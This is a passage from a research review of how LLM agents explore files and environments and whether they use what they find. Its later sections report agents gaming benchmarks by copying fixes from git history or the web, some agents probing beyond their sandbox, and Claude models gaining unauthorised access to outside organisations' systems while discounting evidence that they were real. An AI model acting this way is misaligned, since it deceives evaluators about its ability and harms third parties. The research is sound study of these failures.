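References built from fixes also rely on hindsight. *ContextBench*'s annotators knew where the fix was and could work outwards from it, but an agent has to find the place first, partly by opening plausible files and ruling them out. Those files count as surplus even if any competent programmer would have had to open them. GPT-5's check on the annotated code has the same limitation, because it tests only whether the code is enough to write the fix, not to find where the fix belongs.

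Another weakness of that check is that a model might remember a public fix from training and pass without using the marked code. *VulContextBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding security flaws in code changes, includes a comparison that guards against this. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27.0% of attempts when it saw only the code change, and in 75.1% when it also saw the reference context, so the context gave it information it didn't already have.

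References built from successful runs avoid some of the hindsight problem, since those agents had to search too. But they also include whatever the agents read out of habit. If every model prints whole files, whole files end up in the reference. This may be why Zhang and colleagues' references average 1,578 lines, while the ones that developers marked for *ContextBench* cover nearly as many files but average 460 lines. Similarly, if the scaffold told agents to look at existing tests, those tests would end up in the reference. Taking only the lines that all successful runs read removes unneeded lines that only some of them read, but not those that they all read.

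The reference can also omit useful files. If two agents solve a problem by reading different but equally informative files, neither file is in the overlap, and the reference includes them only if the later review adds them back. The benchmark also leaves out issues that agents rarely solve, and unusual reading may matter most for those issues.

For each task, Kim and colleagues listed the files that at least three of six models had viewed. These lists contained 94% of the changed files, but only 52% of the listed files were changed. The logs don't show whether the models converged on the others because anyone fixing the bug would need them or because models with similar training and instructions start in similar places.

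Some surplus reading looks avoidable. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues had the scaffold tell the agent when it was viewing code relevant to the issue, without saying what to change. GPT-5's success rate rose by 4.6 percentage points and that of Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, by 2.2 points, while costs fell by 20% to 31%. So the agents had been spending effort after they reached the right place. However, the scaffold could identify the relevant code only because it had the developers' fix. Without that information, an agent can't be sure it has found the right file, and looking further is a reasonable way to check. When the scaffold relied on files that other models had viewed, rather than on the real fix, GPT-5 gained 3.0 points, which could be chance (p = 0.08).

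At most, these studies show that agents view around seven files per task that the fix doesn't change. Some of those files are necessary context, some are reasonable checks and some are waste, but nobody has measured the proportions. Seven files is also a small share of a repository, since those in Zhang and colleagues' set average 759 files, excluding tests.

### Does breadth predict success?

Kim and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a run would succeed from its file recall and file precision. Recall had an average weight of 0.90 and precision 0.16, on comparable scales, so finding the right files predicts success much better than avoiding the wrong ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that breadth predicts success, because an agent can reach high recall by opening one well-chosen file. Easy tasks probably also strengthen the link between recall and success,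 since a bug report that names the faulty file makes it easier both to find and to fix.

The *ContextBench* results are consistent with this. The four models rank in the same order on file recall as on tasks solved, but GPT-5 read the most lines and came second. Among five scaffolds running GPT-5, Prometheus had the lowest file precision and solved the most tasks (51.2%), while mini-SWE-agent had the highest precision and solved 47.2%. With 500 tasks, a four-point gap could be noise, but these results show no sign that reading more than a task needs does much harm.

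Comparisons like these can't separate the effect of reading from everything else that differs between agents. Zhang and colleagues ran a better test, in which they showed a coding agent only chosen lines of the repository and asked it to fix the issue. In one condition, the agent saw 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the reference context. In the other, random code from outside the reference replaced whatever was missing.

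On the easier of two sets of 150 issues, the success rate was low when the agent could see half of the reference or less, and much higher when it could see 75%. A fix often seems to need several pieces of evidence, so an agent that stops after finding most of them may do little better than one that found few. The random code did the most harm when none of the reference was visible, lowering success by 7 to 9 points, and made almost no difference once 75% was visible. On the harder set, both the reference and the random code mattered much less, presumably because the agent couldn't write the fix even when it could see the right code.

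Missing context is therefore worse than surplus context, and an agent that is unsure whether a file matters should usually open it. But in the range where surplus context seemed harmless, the experiment tested only small amounts of it. With 75% of the reference visible, at most a quarter of what the agent saw was irrelevant, whereas about 90% of the files in Kim and colleagues' runs were outside their reference. Random code may also be easier to ignore than a neighbouring module that only looks relevant.

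CoSIL's results partly fill this gap. Of the regions it returned, 47% overlapped with nothing in the reference or in the optional passages from successful runs. A coding agent given only CoSIL's selection still fixed 59.3% of 150 issues, compared with 59.7% when given the reference and 48.0% when given Claude Code's much narrower selection. This is good evidence that high recall can make up for a lot of noise.

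Zhang and colleagues also compared 14 ways of selecting code, and the results don't clearly favour selecting less of it. Successful repair correlated best with context efficiency, the share of returned lines that belong to the reference or to those optional passages. The correlation was 0.95, against 0.62 for line recall. But the 14 include random selection and keyword search, which return hardly anything useful and lead to few fixes, and these extremes account for much of the correlation. By rank order alone, line recall correlates slightly better with repair than context efficiency does, at 0.80 against 0.74.

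Among the agents alone, neither measure reliably predicts whether issues get fixed. The bug-locating tool OrcaLoca scored 0.32 on context efficiency and covered 3% of the reference lines, yet its selections led to fixes for 45.3% of issues, close to Claude Code's 48.0%. The controlled experiment deserves more weight than these correlations, and its results favour reading more.

Reading more can help only if the agent has missed something, and how often that happens varies a lot between tasks. In SWE-agent, GPT-5 failed 163 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It had viewed fewer than half of the changed files in only 6.7% of those failures, and in 68.1% it edited at least half of the right functions but still got the fix wrong. On PolyBench, it viewed fewer than half of the changed files in 18.8% of failures, and in another 41.3% it found the files but saw fewer than half of the changed functions.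 Broader or closer reading could therefore have helped much more often on PolyBench. These figures probably understate the benefit of reading more on both benchmarks, because a failure like the one in Requests, where the agent edits the right place without having read enough around it, counts as a bad edit.

Finding the right source matters even more when the task is mostly a search. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), agents have to work out which item a remark in a conversation refers to. Among the stronger models, 70% to 92% of failures happened before the agent had seen the right item. Once they had seen it, the models chose it in 87% to 91% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash explored more broadly than the others and did better overall, while Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code made fewer tool calls and was slightly less accurate.

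The link is weaker in some other settings. *CTFExplorer* (2026) gives agents several websites to break into and measures how efficiently they turn exploration into success. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.5%, and the five other models scored between 12.5% and 22.6%. *CTFExplorer* cites these scores as confirmation that broader exploration does not always bring more success, but a low efficiency score alone doesn't show that, because an agent that tries more targets can solve more of them and still be less efficient.

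*EconEvals* (2025) reports no consistent relationship between how much models explored and how well they did on purchasing and scheduling problems. In four of six cases, the correlation was modest and not statistically significant. Two prompts designed to encourage exploration did not consistently increase it. The models date from early 2025 or before, and exploring in these problems means trying different solutions, so the result is weak evidence about reading files.

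*Studying Without a Syllabus* (Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues, 2026) examined exploration before the agent has a task. Claude Opus 4.8 explored an environment and left notes, indexes or scripts for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which then attempted tasks that Opus had never seen. When Opus also had a library of ready-made study methods, this preparation raised Haiku's average score on all six benchmarks. On AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.67. Spending more on the study phase didn't reliably raise scores further, which suggests that the benefits of exploration can run out fairly early. However, the budget was in dollars, so it measures only indirectly how many files Opus read.

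How early to explore probably depends on the environment. Samuel and colleagues also tested Corpus2Skill, a fixed procedure that summarises a collection of documents and sorts them by topic. On a collection of 100,195 documents, it raised Haiku's score from 0.20 to 0.47, far more than any other method did. On three of the other five benchmarks, the score was slightly lower than with no preparation. One of those three, DABStep, has only seven files, few enough for an agent to open them all during the task.

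## Exploration when no task is set

A task's wording points an agent to some files, and the agent can stop looking once it has enough to finish. Without a task to guide or end the search, the files an agent opens depend on the model, the scaffold and the environment. This is the closest an experiment can get to unprompted exploration. However, no particular file is required, so there is no reference context for computing recall and precision, and researchers have to count reads or turns instead.

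Setting no task makes a test less realistic, because people seldom start an agent and give it nothing to do. An agent without a task also has no obvious stopping point, so it may fill its remaining turns with actions it would never take in ordinary work. Vague requests are more common. Kozachek and Srivastava give the examples "have a look at the proposals" and "see where we stand", which leave nearly everything to the agent.

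### Four folders of public-service records

Kozachek and Srivastava built four folders, each for a different recurring job: allocating a city's participatory budget, planning a hospital's ward coverage, assembling a college's course catalogue and monitoring a municipality's waterways. Each folder holds a README, records such as budgets and staffing tables, and documents on procedures, the people involved and the schedule. Each has nine to eleven files to read besides the README and other introductory files. These files contain unresolved problems, such as pending reviews and gaps in the data. A specialist in each field checked that the material was plausible.

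Nothing in a folder changes unless the agent changes it. Because there are no outside events to respond to, such as a colleague's reply or a new file, any difference in behaviour must come from the model, the prompt or chance.

Ten models worked in each of the four folders under four prompts, 15 times per prompt, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. The researchers later added 600 runs with a fifth prompt, which mentions the files but sets no definite task.

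| Prompt | Runs | Read at least one record | Produced something |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." or "You have no assigned task." | 1,800 | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." | 600 | 90% | 19% |
| "Create a short text file summarizing the files in the directory." | 600 | 50.0% | 86.0% |

A run "produced something" if the agent created a file or set itself a task. The percentages in the middle row cover only nine models because Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer available.

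Agents spent 84.1% of all 93,594 turns exploring, but little of that exploration covered anything new. The re-reads mentioned earlier made up 27.3% of all turns, first reads of the records 7.9%, and introductory files 12.0%. The rest of the exploration, 36.9% of all turns, was presumably mostly directory listings.

The 96.9% in the table is a weak measure of breadth, because opening a single record is enough to count. The turn counts can be used to estimate roughly how many records agents opened. Agents read a record for the first time in about 7,400 turns. Even if all of these first reads had happened in the 1,800 open-ended runs, they would average about four per run, out of nine to eleven files. The classifier gives each turn only one label, so it may have missed some reads, but in the average run the agent probably left more than half of the files unopened.

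Long runs also count for more when results are given as a share of turns, so Mistral Small's repetitive 50-turn run has more than five times the weight of Claude Sonnet 4's nine-turn run. In 80.3% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the turn or time limit. The 84.1% is therefore partly due to how rarely these agents stopped.

Kozachek and Srivastava also report 17.7 re-reads per open-ended run, or about 31,900 in total. Their other figure, that re-reads make up 27.3% of all turns, gives only about 25,600, so the two figures must be based on different definitions of a re-read.

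*Read and Ignore* takes its title from how rarely agents acted on the problems they read about. In open-ended runs by nine of the models, the agent mentioned at least one of the unresolved problems 72% of the time but worked on one only 4.3% of the time. The setup may explain some of this inaction, because in 32.4% of all open-ended runs the agent wrote that it needed an instruction but had no way to ask for one.

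### How an explicit task changes reading

When agents had to write a summary, the share of runs in which they read any record fell from 96.9% to 50.0%. Kozachek and Srivastava conclude that agents write the summary without reading what they summarise. That is probably true of many runs, but the prompt is ambiguous. An agent could take "the files in the directory" to mean only the top level of each folder, which contains a README and several subfolders.

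Run length also affects the comparison. Agents that completed the summary took 16.1 turns on average, and in one run DeepSeek V3 finished in three. An agent with 50 turns and nothing else to do has many more chances to open at least one record. The comparison therefore doesn't show that having a task makes an agent less inclined to look around at any given moment. But an agent with an easy task often stops before it has looked at much, so it may miss problems that someone hoped it would notice along the way.

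Mentioning the files without asking for a specific product had much less effect, so the request for a specific product seems to be what reduces reading. For the same nine models, the share of runs in which a model read at least one record fell only from 97% to 90%. The only models that read none in some of these runs were three small ones, Gemma 3 12B (which read a record in 48% of them), Llama 3.1 8B (78%) and Apertus 8B (85%).

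Removing only part of a task may have the opposite effect. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and made the goal, context or constraints of each vague or left them out. They tested five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in four scaffolds. When the context was unclear, for instance because the request no longer named the right data source, agents used an average of 66,600 more tokens than with full instructions and did not succeed more often. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents used some of these tokens to find and compare possible sources. That would be broader exploration, but they counted tokens, not reads, so they could not confirm it.

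### The same models in a nearly empty sandbox

*Read and Ignore* builds on an earlier study by Kozachek, *Do What You Want* (2026). The earlier study put the same ten models in a sandbox that contained only two files beyond the introductory ones, and ran each of the four original prompts 25 times per model, for 1,000 runs. The agents mostly kept inspecting the same surroundings without starting a project. These runs could last up to 100 turns, so Kozachek and Srivastava compared only the first 50 turns of each with the new runs.

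Adding real records barely changed how often agents produced something. They did so in 16.0% of open-ended runs in the sandbox and 18.7% in the folders, a difference that could be due to chance. The rates for individual models changed more. Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 10.7% to 32.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 49.3% to 33.9%.

The researchers ranked the models in each environment and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation to see whether the order stayed the same. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

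| What the ranking is based on | Correlation between the two environments |
|---|---|
| How often the agent ends the run itself | 0.87 |
| Re-reads per run | 0.81 |
| How often the agent produces something | 0.79 |
| Turns spent testing limits, such as blocked imports | 0.64 |
| How often the agent reads the records | 0.19 |

The ranking by output carries over well between two different environments, with a correlation of 0.79. That is nearly as high as one could expect, since the correlation was 0.85 when Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one prompt in one folder. The ranking by reading hardly carries over.

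The data are too weak to show that models have a stable tendency to produce things but no stable tendency to read. In the folders, the ten models averaged 96.9%, so most must have been close to 100%, and tiny differences decided their order. The sandbox had only two files to read, and 54.7% of Gemma 3 12B's turns there were commands the scaffold couldn't interpret, which adds noise. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7, by the usual approximation.

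Still, at least one model's reading rate differed by 54.7 percentage points between the two environments, so its sandbox score would have been a very poor guide to its behavior in the other. A single breadth score per model may therefore be unreliable if it is measured in only one environment. A test with two files can't show which models would read ten, and a test that records only whether the agent opened any file can't distinguish between models that nearly always open one. A better score would be the share of available files that the agent opened, measured in several environments of different sizes. If the models ranked in the same order across those environments, a single score for each would make sense. The correlation of 0.81 for re-reads suggests that some exploration habits persist across environments.

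Experiments should also vary the wording of the prompt. In 320 further runs, two of the models got reworded versions of the open-ended prompts, such as "It is entirely up to you what you do." Llama 3.1 8B still wrote files with generic content and Qwen2.5 7B still kept re-reading, but the rates changed a lot. Llama produced something in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording and the folder.

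In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested six models from 2025 with no files to explore. The models had a memory store and a way to message the operator, and were told they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model ran three times. GPT-5 and o3 started a project every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 spent every run on questions about its own nature. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", so the behaviour was partly prompted. The models differed in what they chose to think about, but a test without files can't show which of them would read more files.

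### Asking agents what they learned

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Task2Quiz, which tests what an agent knows about an environment after working in it, something that counting reads doesn't show. The agents do have tasks, but many of the questions go beyond what the tasks required.

The environments are 30 text games, each with 3 to 20 rooms, containing doors, boxes, keys and other objects. A program writes a possible task for every reachable room and object. It then repeatedly picks the task that covers the most places and objects not yet covered, until an agent that completes all the chosen tasks would go everywhere. This gives 224 tasks. Afterwards the agent answers a total of 1,967 questions about where objects are, which rooms connect, which direction one room lies from another, which key fits which lock, and whether things are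 open or locked.

Each question has a condition that the agent must have met to know the answer. For example, it must have reached the kitchen to say where the apple is. If it never did, the correct response is that the question can't be answered. The quiz score is the share of all questions, including the unanswerable ones, that the agent gets right.

| Model | Tasks completed | Location questions | Open-or-locked questions | All questions |
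|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 63% | 36% | 50% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61% | 63% | 36% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64% | 68% | 28% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 63% | 44% | 59% |

Task completion was a poor measure of an agent's knowledge. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the smallest games and far fewer in the largest, but its quiz score stayed fairly steady.

Liu and colleagues conclude that exploration limits agents more than memory does. Part of their evidence comes from testing three memory systems, which store notes during the run and retrieve them later, with each of the three open models. Only two of the nine combinations beat an agent that kept its full history in the prompt. Agents with the full history still got barely more than half of the questions right, so losing stored information can't be the main problem.

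Agents did best on questions about locations, which they often see on entering a room, and usually worst on whether something is open or locked, which they may learn only by trying it. Liu and colleagues infer that agents don't try enough things, and suggest this is because agents are trained to finish tasks in few steps.

This inference is weaker than it looks, because the quiz scoring was meant not to depend on how much an agent explored. An agent that never tried a box gets full marks for answering that it can't know whether the box is locked. A low score could mean that agents guess about boxes they never tried, or that they misremember the ones they did. Qwen3-32B, for example, completed by far the fewest tasks of the four but had the highest quiz score, possibly because it saw less and so faced more questions to which "can't be answered" was correct.

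The share of questions an agent had seen enough to answer would be a much better measure of its exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, the share of preset checkpoints an agent reaches while exploring freely. Exploration is still plausibly the bottleneck, which would fit the drop in reading when agents had a summary to write, but Task2Quiz supports this only indirectly.

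### Newer models

Four of the ten models in *Read and Ignore* are small (7 to 12 billion parameters), and most of the others date from 2025. Models from late 2026 may behave quite differently. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on them, although all 2,400 runs together cost only about $120.

Several recent tests come close to setting no task, but each keeps some instruction or goal. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, but its agents have prediction problems to solve and are told to explore their workspace first. The agent in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of interactive puzzles, isn't told the objective but explores in order to find it and win. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) sets its own tasks, but only because its loop includes a step for doing so.

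The nearest equivalent on newer models is an experiment in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026). It gave coding agents control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each run started with the word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, an automatic reply told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Thirteen agents using Claude Opus 4.7, five using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 each spent 30 hours on the island.

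The Opus agents climbed hills, built towers, made pictures with the cubes, invented sports and ran experiments on the island's physics. The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents tried a much narrower range of activities. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground. However, each model ran in its own company's scaffold, which may explain some of the difference.

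The researchers ran five more Opus agents with shorter instructions that no longer described the agent as naturally curious and easily bored, since that description could itself encourage exploration. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. They kept the automatic replies and hourly restarts. Without the restarts, agents had tended to fall into idle loops after a few hours, much like the agents in the public-service folders.

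Agents using the same model also differed. Eight of the 13 Opus agents reached the island's highest point, while one never got onto a raised platform. Early on, that agent wrongly noted that jumping was useless for climbing, and it later added "Climbing is a dead end". Its notes were kept through each restart, so the mistake narrowed its exploration for the rest of the run.

A single command lists every object on the island, so agents have few sources to open, and breadth there means variety of activity rather than amount of reading. Unlike the public-service folders, the island also responds to what agents do. That may be one reason the Opus agents kept finding new things to do, but the model, run length and instructions also differed.

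In trial runs, before Cloos and colleagues closed off the rest of the computer, some agents read the source code that defined the island. Others found parallel runs and began interacting with them, or worked out from the surrounding folders that they were part of an experiment. The researchers don't report how often this happened, so it shows only that recent agents sometimes search well beyond the intended environment.

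## Whether agents use what they come across

Reading widely helps only if the agent does something with what it reads, and in the public-service folders most agents mentioned problems without working on them. For any single fact in an environment, such as a warning in a log,

P(used) = P(seen) × P(followed up, given seen).

Broader exploration raises the first factor but does not directly affect the second. It could even lower the second, since a warning is easier to miss among sixty files than among six.

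### Complete answers in plain view

In results published in April 2026, Engländer and colleagues measured both factors by planting answers in the agents' environments. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and in SWE-bench Verified, the answer was a script. In AppWorld, it was an extra command, described in the help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

Each agent attempted each task n = 10 times. If c of those runs discovered the answer, the chance that at least one of k runs discovers it is

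discovery@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random all missed the answer. The formula for interaction@k is the same, except that c counts the runs that interacted with the answer. If four of ten runs opened the script, interaction@1 is 1 − 6/10 = 40% and interaction@3 is 1 − 20/120 = 83%. A single run is enough to push interaction@10 to 100% for that task, so the figures for k = 1 are the ones that describe an agent doing a job once.

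The three models were gpt-oss-120b (at high reasoning effort), GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning fine-tuned on terminal tasks. The last column is interaction divided by discovery.

| Benchmark | Model | discovery@1 | interaction@1 | Follow-up after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
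| SWE-bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b saw the script in 81% of runs and interacted with it in 46% of those, or 37% of all runs. Seeing the script in every run would have raised the interaction rate only to 46%, assuming the model followed up at the same rate in the runs where it had missed the script. Following up every discovery would have raised the interaction rate to 81%. In AppWorld, better discovery could have added almost nothing to the interaction rate.

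Engländer and colleagues conclude that, in most runs, agents ignore the answers they discover. That is true on SWE-bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench two of the three models followed up on about 63% of their discoveries.

The discovery rates also depend partly on the prompts. Agents in AppWorld had instructions to run the help command that lists the solution, so discovery near 100% there shows that they follow instructions but is little evidence of how broadly they explore. Agents in Terminal-Bench had instructions to investigate every file they discovered before starting the task. That should have raised follow-up as well as discovery, which makes the unopened scripts more surprising.

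Opening the script counts as an interaction, even if the agent doesn't follow it. Planting the script raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 44.5% to 55.9%. On SWE-bench, the rate rose only from 45.9% to 46.9%, although 17.4% of runs interacted with the script. If all of those runs had followed it, the gain should have been around nine points. Small differences here are unreliable (in AppWorld, success rose by 2.6 points when only about one run in 200 called the solution command), but a nine-point gain would be easy to detect. A version of Command A fine-tuned on coding tasks gained 8.6 points on SWE-bench and interacted with the script in 21.5% of runs, so some agents make much better use of what they open.

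### What changes the follow-up rate

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the script much more often at higher reasoning effort. At low effort, it discovered the script in 63% of runs and followed up on 17.65% of those discoveries. It followed up on 36.68% at medium effort and 45.69% at high effort. The share of all runs in which it interacted with the script rose from 11% at low effort to 37% at high effort. Better discovery alone would have raised that share to about 14%, and better follow-up alone to about 29%, so most of the improvement came from following up more often. In AppWorld, the share stayed below 1% at every effort level.

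Changing the prompt helped less. With a basic prompt and high effort, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the script in 23% of Terminal-Bench runs. Telling it to explore first raised this to 29%, and also telling it to be curious raised it to 30%. The instruction to investigate every file, which became the default prompt, produced the 37% in the table. Even with that instruction, the agent didn't interact with the script in over half of the runs where it saw it. A prompt to reflect after each command reached 31%, but its printed text also includes the instruction to investigate every file, so it's unclear what that condition tested.

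Success on the original Terminal-Bench, where nothing was planted, rose along with interaction, from 40.0% under the basic prompt to 44.5% under the most demanding one. Engländer and colleagues take this as evidence that curiosity helps with ordinary work. Curiosity may help, but the benchmark has only 80 tasks, and an instruction to examine everything could improve success in other ways.

In the same paper, giving the agent a dedicated file-editing tool in addition to a shell raised success on SWE-bench for both models and both scaffolds tested, but lowered follow-up every time. In the SWE-agent scaffold, gpt-oss-120b's follow-up fell from 18% to 8.5%. In Terminus, the default scaffold for Terminal-Bench, it fell from 18% to 11%. The paper's claim that the most curious configurations also perform best therefore holds for the prompts but not for the tools. Its summary that a shell alone roughly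 doubles interaction is also too strong, since in Terminus the increase was 54% for gpt-oss-120b and 13% for Command A.

When agents did interact with the script, they did so at a median step of 18 with the editing tool and 15 without it, so the tool doesn't seem to have merely delayed the interactions. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with an editor go straight to editing and spend less time examining their surroundings.

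They also tested the effect of narrow training data by fine-tuning Command A on gpt-oss-120b's shortest successful run for each task. They trained one version on a broad range of terminal tasks and another only on AppWorld tasks, with three training runs for each.

| Tested on | Training data | discovery@1 | interaction@1 | interaction@10 | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | broad | 90.8% | 6.3% | 41.5% | 34.5% |
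| | AppWorld only | 98.4% | 3.7% | 26.9% | 44.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | broad | 79.7% | 50.3% | 92.9% | 45.1% |
| | AppWorld only | about 65% | 40.8% | 81.7% | 44.6% |

On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version solved more tasks on a single attempt (pass@1) but called the solution command less often, and this held for every training run. On Terminal-Bench, it also interacted with the script less often, which Engländer and colleagues treat as the same loss of curiosity. But both versions followed up about 63% of their discoveries there, so the narrow version interacted less because it saw the script less often.

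This experiment compares narrow training with broad training. Comparing the model before and after training wasn't practical, because it could hardly do the tasks without task-specific training. The researchers also tried three ways of training agents to use unexpected information, such as removing files partway through a run and later restoring them, but none raised interaction rates.

### Overlooked or distrusted

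An agent might leave a file called `solution.sh` alone because it looks like a trap. To check whether this happened, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 judge the runs in which an agent discovered the answer but didn't interact with it.

| Agent and benchmark | Never mentioned it | Mentioned it, made no plan | Suspected a trap | Preferred its own approach | Planned to use it, didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
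| gpt-oss-120b, Terminal-Bench | 50.0% | 44.6% | 0% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AppWorld | 78.3% | 21.0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-bench | 96.8% | 0.8% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench | 75.7% | 19.5% | 0% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| GLM-4.7, AppWorld | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7, SWE-bench | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |

The judge found no case in which an agent rejected what it came across out of suspicion. In a typical AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b listed the available apps in its reasoning, with "solution" between "simple_note" and "splitwise", then turned to the phone app, which the task called for.

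The researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand and found the quoted evidence correct each time. The judge would miss distrust that an agent never wrote down, but two results make this less likely. More reasoning led to more interaction, and renaming the file had almost no effect. On Terminal-Bench, agents interacted with the answer just as often when it was in an ordinary `README.md`.

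The agents could use the answer when something drew their attention to it. After gpt-oss-120b first saw the answer on Terminal-Bench, a scaffold prompt asking whether anything it had observed might be relevant raised interaction from 37% to 53%. When the task instructions included finding and running the script, interaction reached 95% and success 82%.

### When agents did use what they found

In other cases, agents have used answers left in their environment by accident. Each SWE-bench task uses a copy of a repository set back to its state before the developers' fix. But Git, the program that stores the version history, keeps later commits unless someone removes them, so the agent's copy could contain the fix.

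In early September 2025, Jacob Kahn of Meta's AI research lab reported in a GitHub issue titled "Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation" that agents had been searching the version history and copying fixes from later commits. The Star's *Popular AI model performance benchmark may be flawed, Meta researchers warn* (2025) quotes him: "We've identified multiple loopholes with SWE-bench Verified". Members of the SWE-bench team replied that their code for hiding later commits had a bug, which they had fixed. They said the leak affected a tiny fraction of runs and seemed to involve only recent models, though the only check at that point was a quick search of past runs.

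Agents can look at the version history without cheating. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, includes instructions for a judge of such runs. According to the instructions, reading past commits is normal debugging, reading the future fix is a leak, and confusing the two is the most common source of false accusations.

Removing the leaked commits shows how much agents had gained from them. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports scores for eight models on 300 tasks before and after such a clean-up. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. None of the eight scores rose. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller drops could be noise.

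*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports much heavier use of found answers. Its author, Jain, works at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. An automated auditor reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of runs and took it from the repository's history in 9%. Among successful runs, 63% used a retrieved fix.

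When Jain removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The 63% of successes with a retrieved fix had made up about 55 points of the original score, so the agent could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving anything. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

These agents were mostly looking for a fix when they found one, whereas the agents in the planted-answer experiments were looking for something else, such as the phone app's commands. Engländer and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to act on information they sought and to ignore information they didn't. The leaks fit this idea but don't prove it, because the models that used fixes most in these reports were from 2026, while the models that overlooked planted answers were from 2025. The reports also don't include how often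 an agent had the fix on screen and ignored it, so there is no follow-up rate to compare with the 46%.

In one of Jain's examples, an agent followed up an unexpected result. It was trying to reproduce a bug in jq, a data-processing tool, with the copy already installed on the machine. The bug didn't appear because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and began searching for the solution.

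Agents also search for answers when there are none. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, with no internet access and no future commits in the repository. Nearly every model still tried to find an existing fix on some tasks, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some searched beyond the repository, in the rest of the file system. Measured by files or folders, this is broad exploration, but the agent is looking for one thing and may not notice anything else it comes across.

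Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, making no such attempts apart from checking installed packages on one task, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui infers that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Jain found that Opus 4.8 retrieved fixes in most of its successful runs. The two studies used different scaffolds and tasks and made different sources available, so Gui's 20 tasks don't show how the model generally behaves when an answer is available.

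### Evidence that agents saw and discounted

An agent can also notice a fact and explain it away. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in cybersecurity tests. Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

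The models saw plenty of evidence that these systems were real. Anthropic showed each command output from Claude Mythos 5's run, in isolation, to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled about 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of a simulation, and didn't address the question for the remaining 27%.

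The corresponding figures for an internal research model were 66% and 31%, but they cover only the period when it was testing whether the internet was real. The model later recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. In replays from that point, it stopped only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

The gap between fresh copies and the original run partly reflects what each one knew. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the output looked real, which drew their attention to the question. The model in the run had been told it had no internet access, so some scepticism about contrary evidence was reasonable. But these differences don't explain the results when Anthropic replayed part of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs of a real system. At one decision point, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose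 from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs. It abandoned that route only when told unambiguously that it had reached a live system on the public internet.

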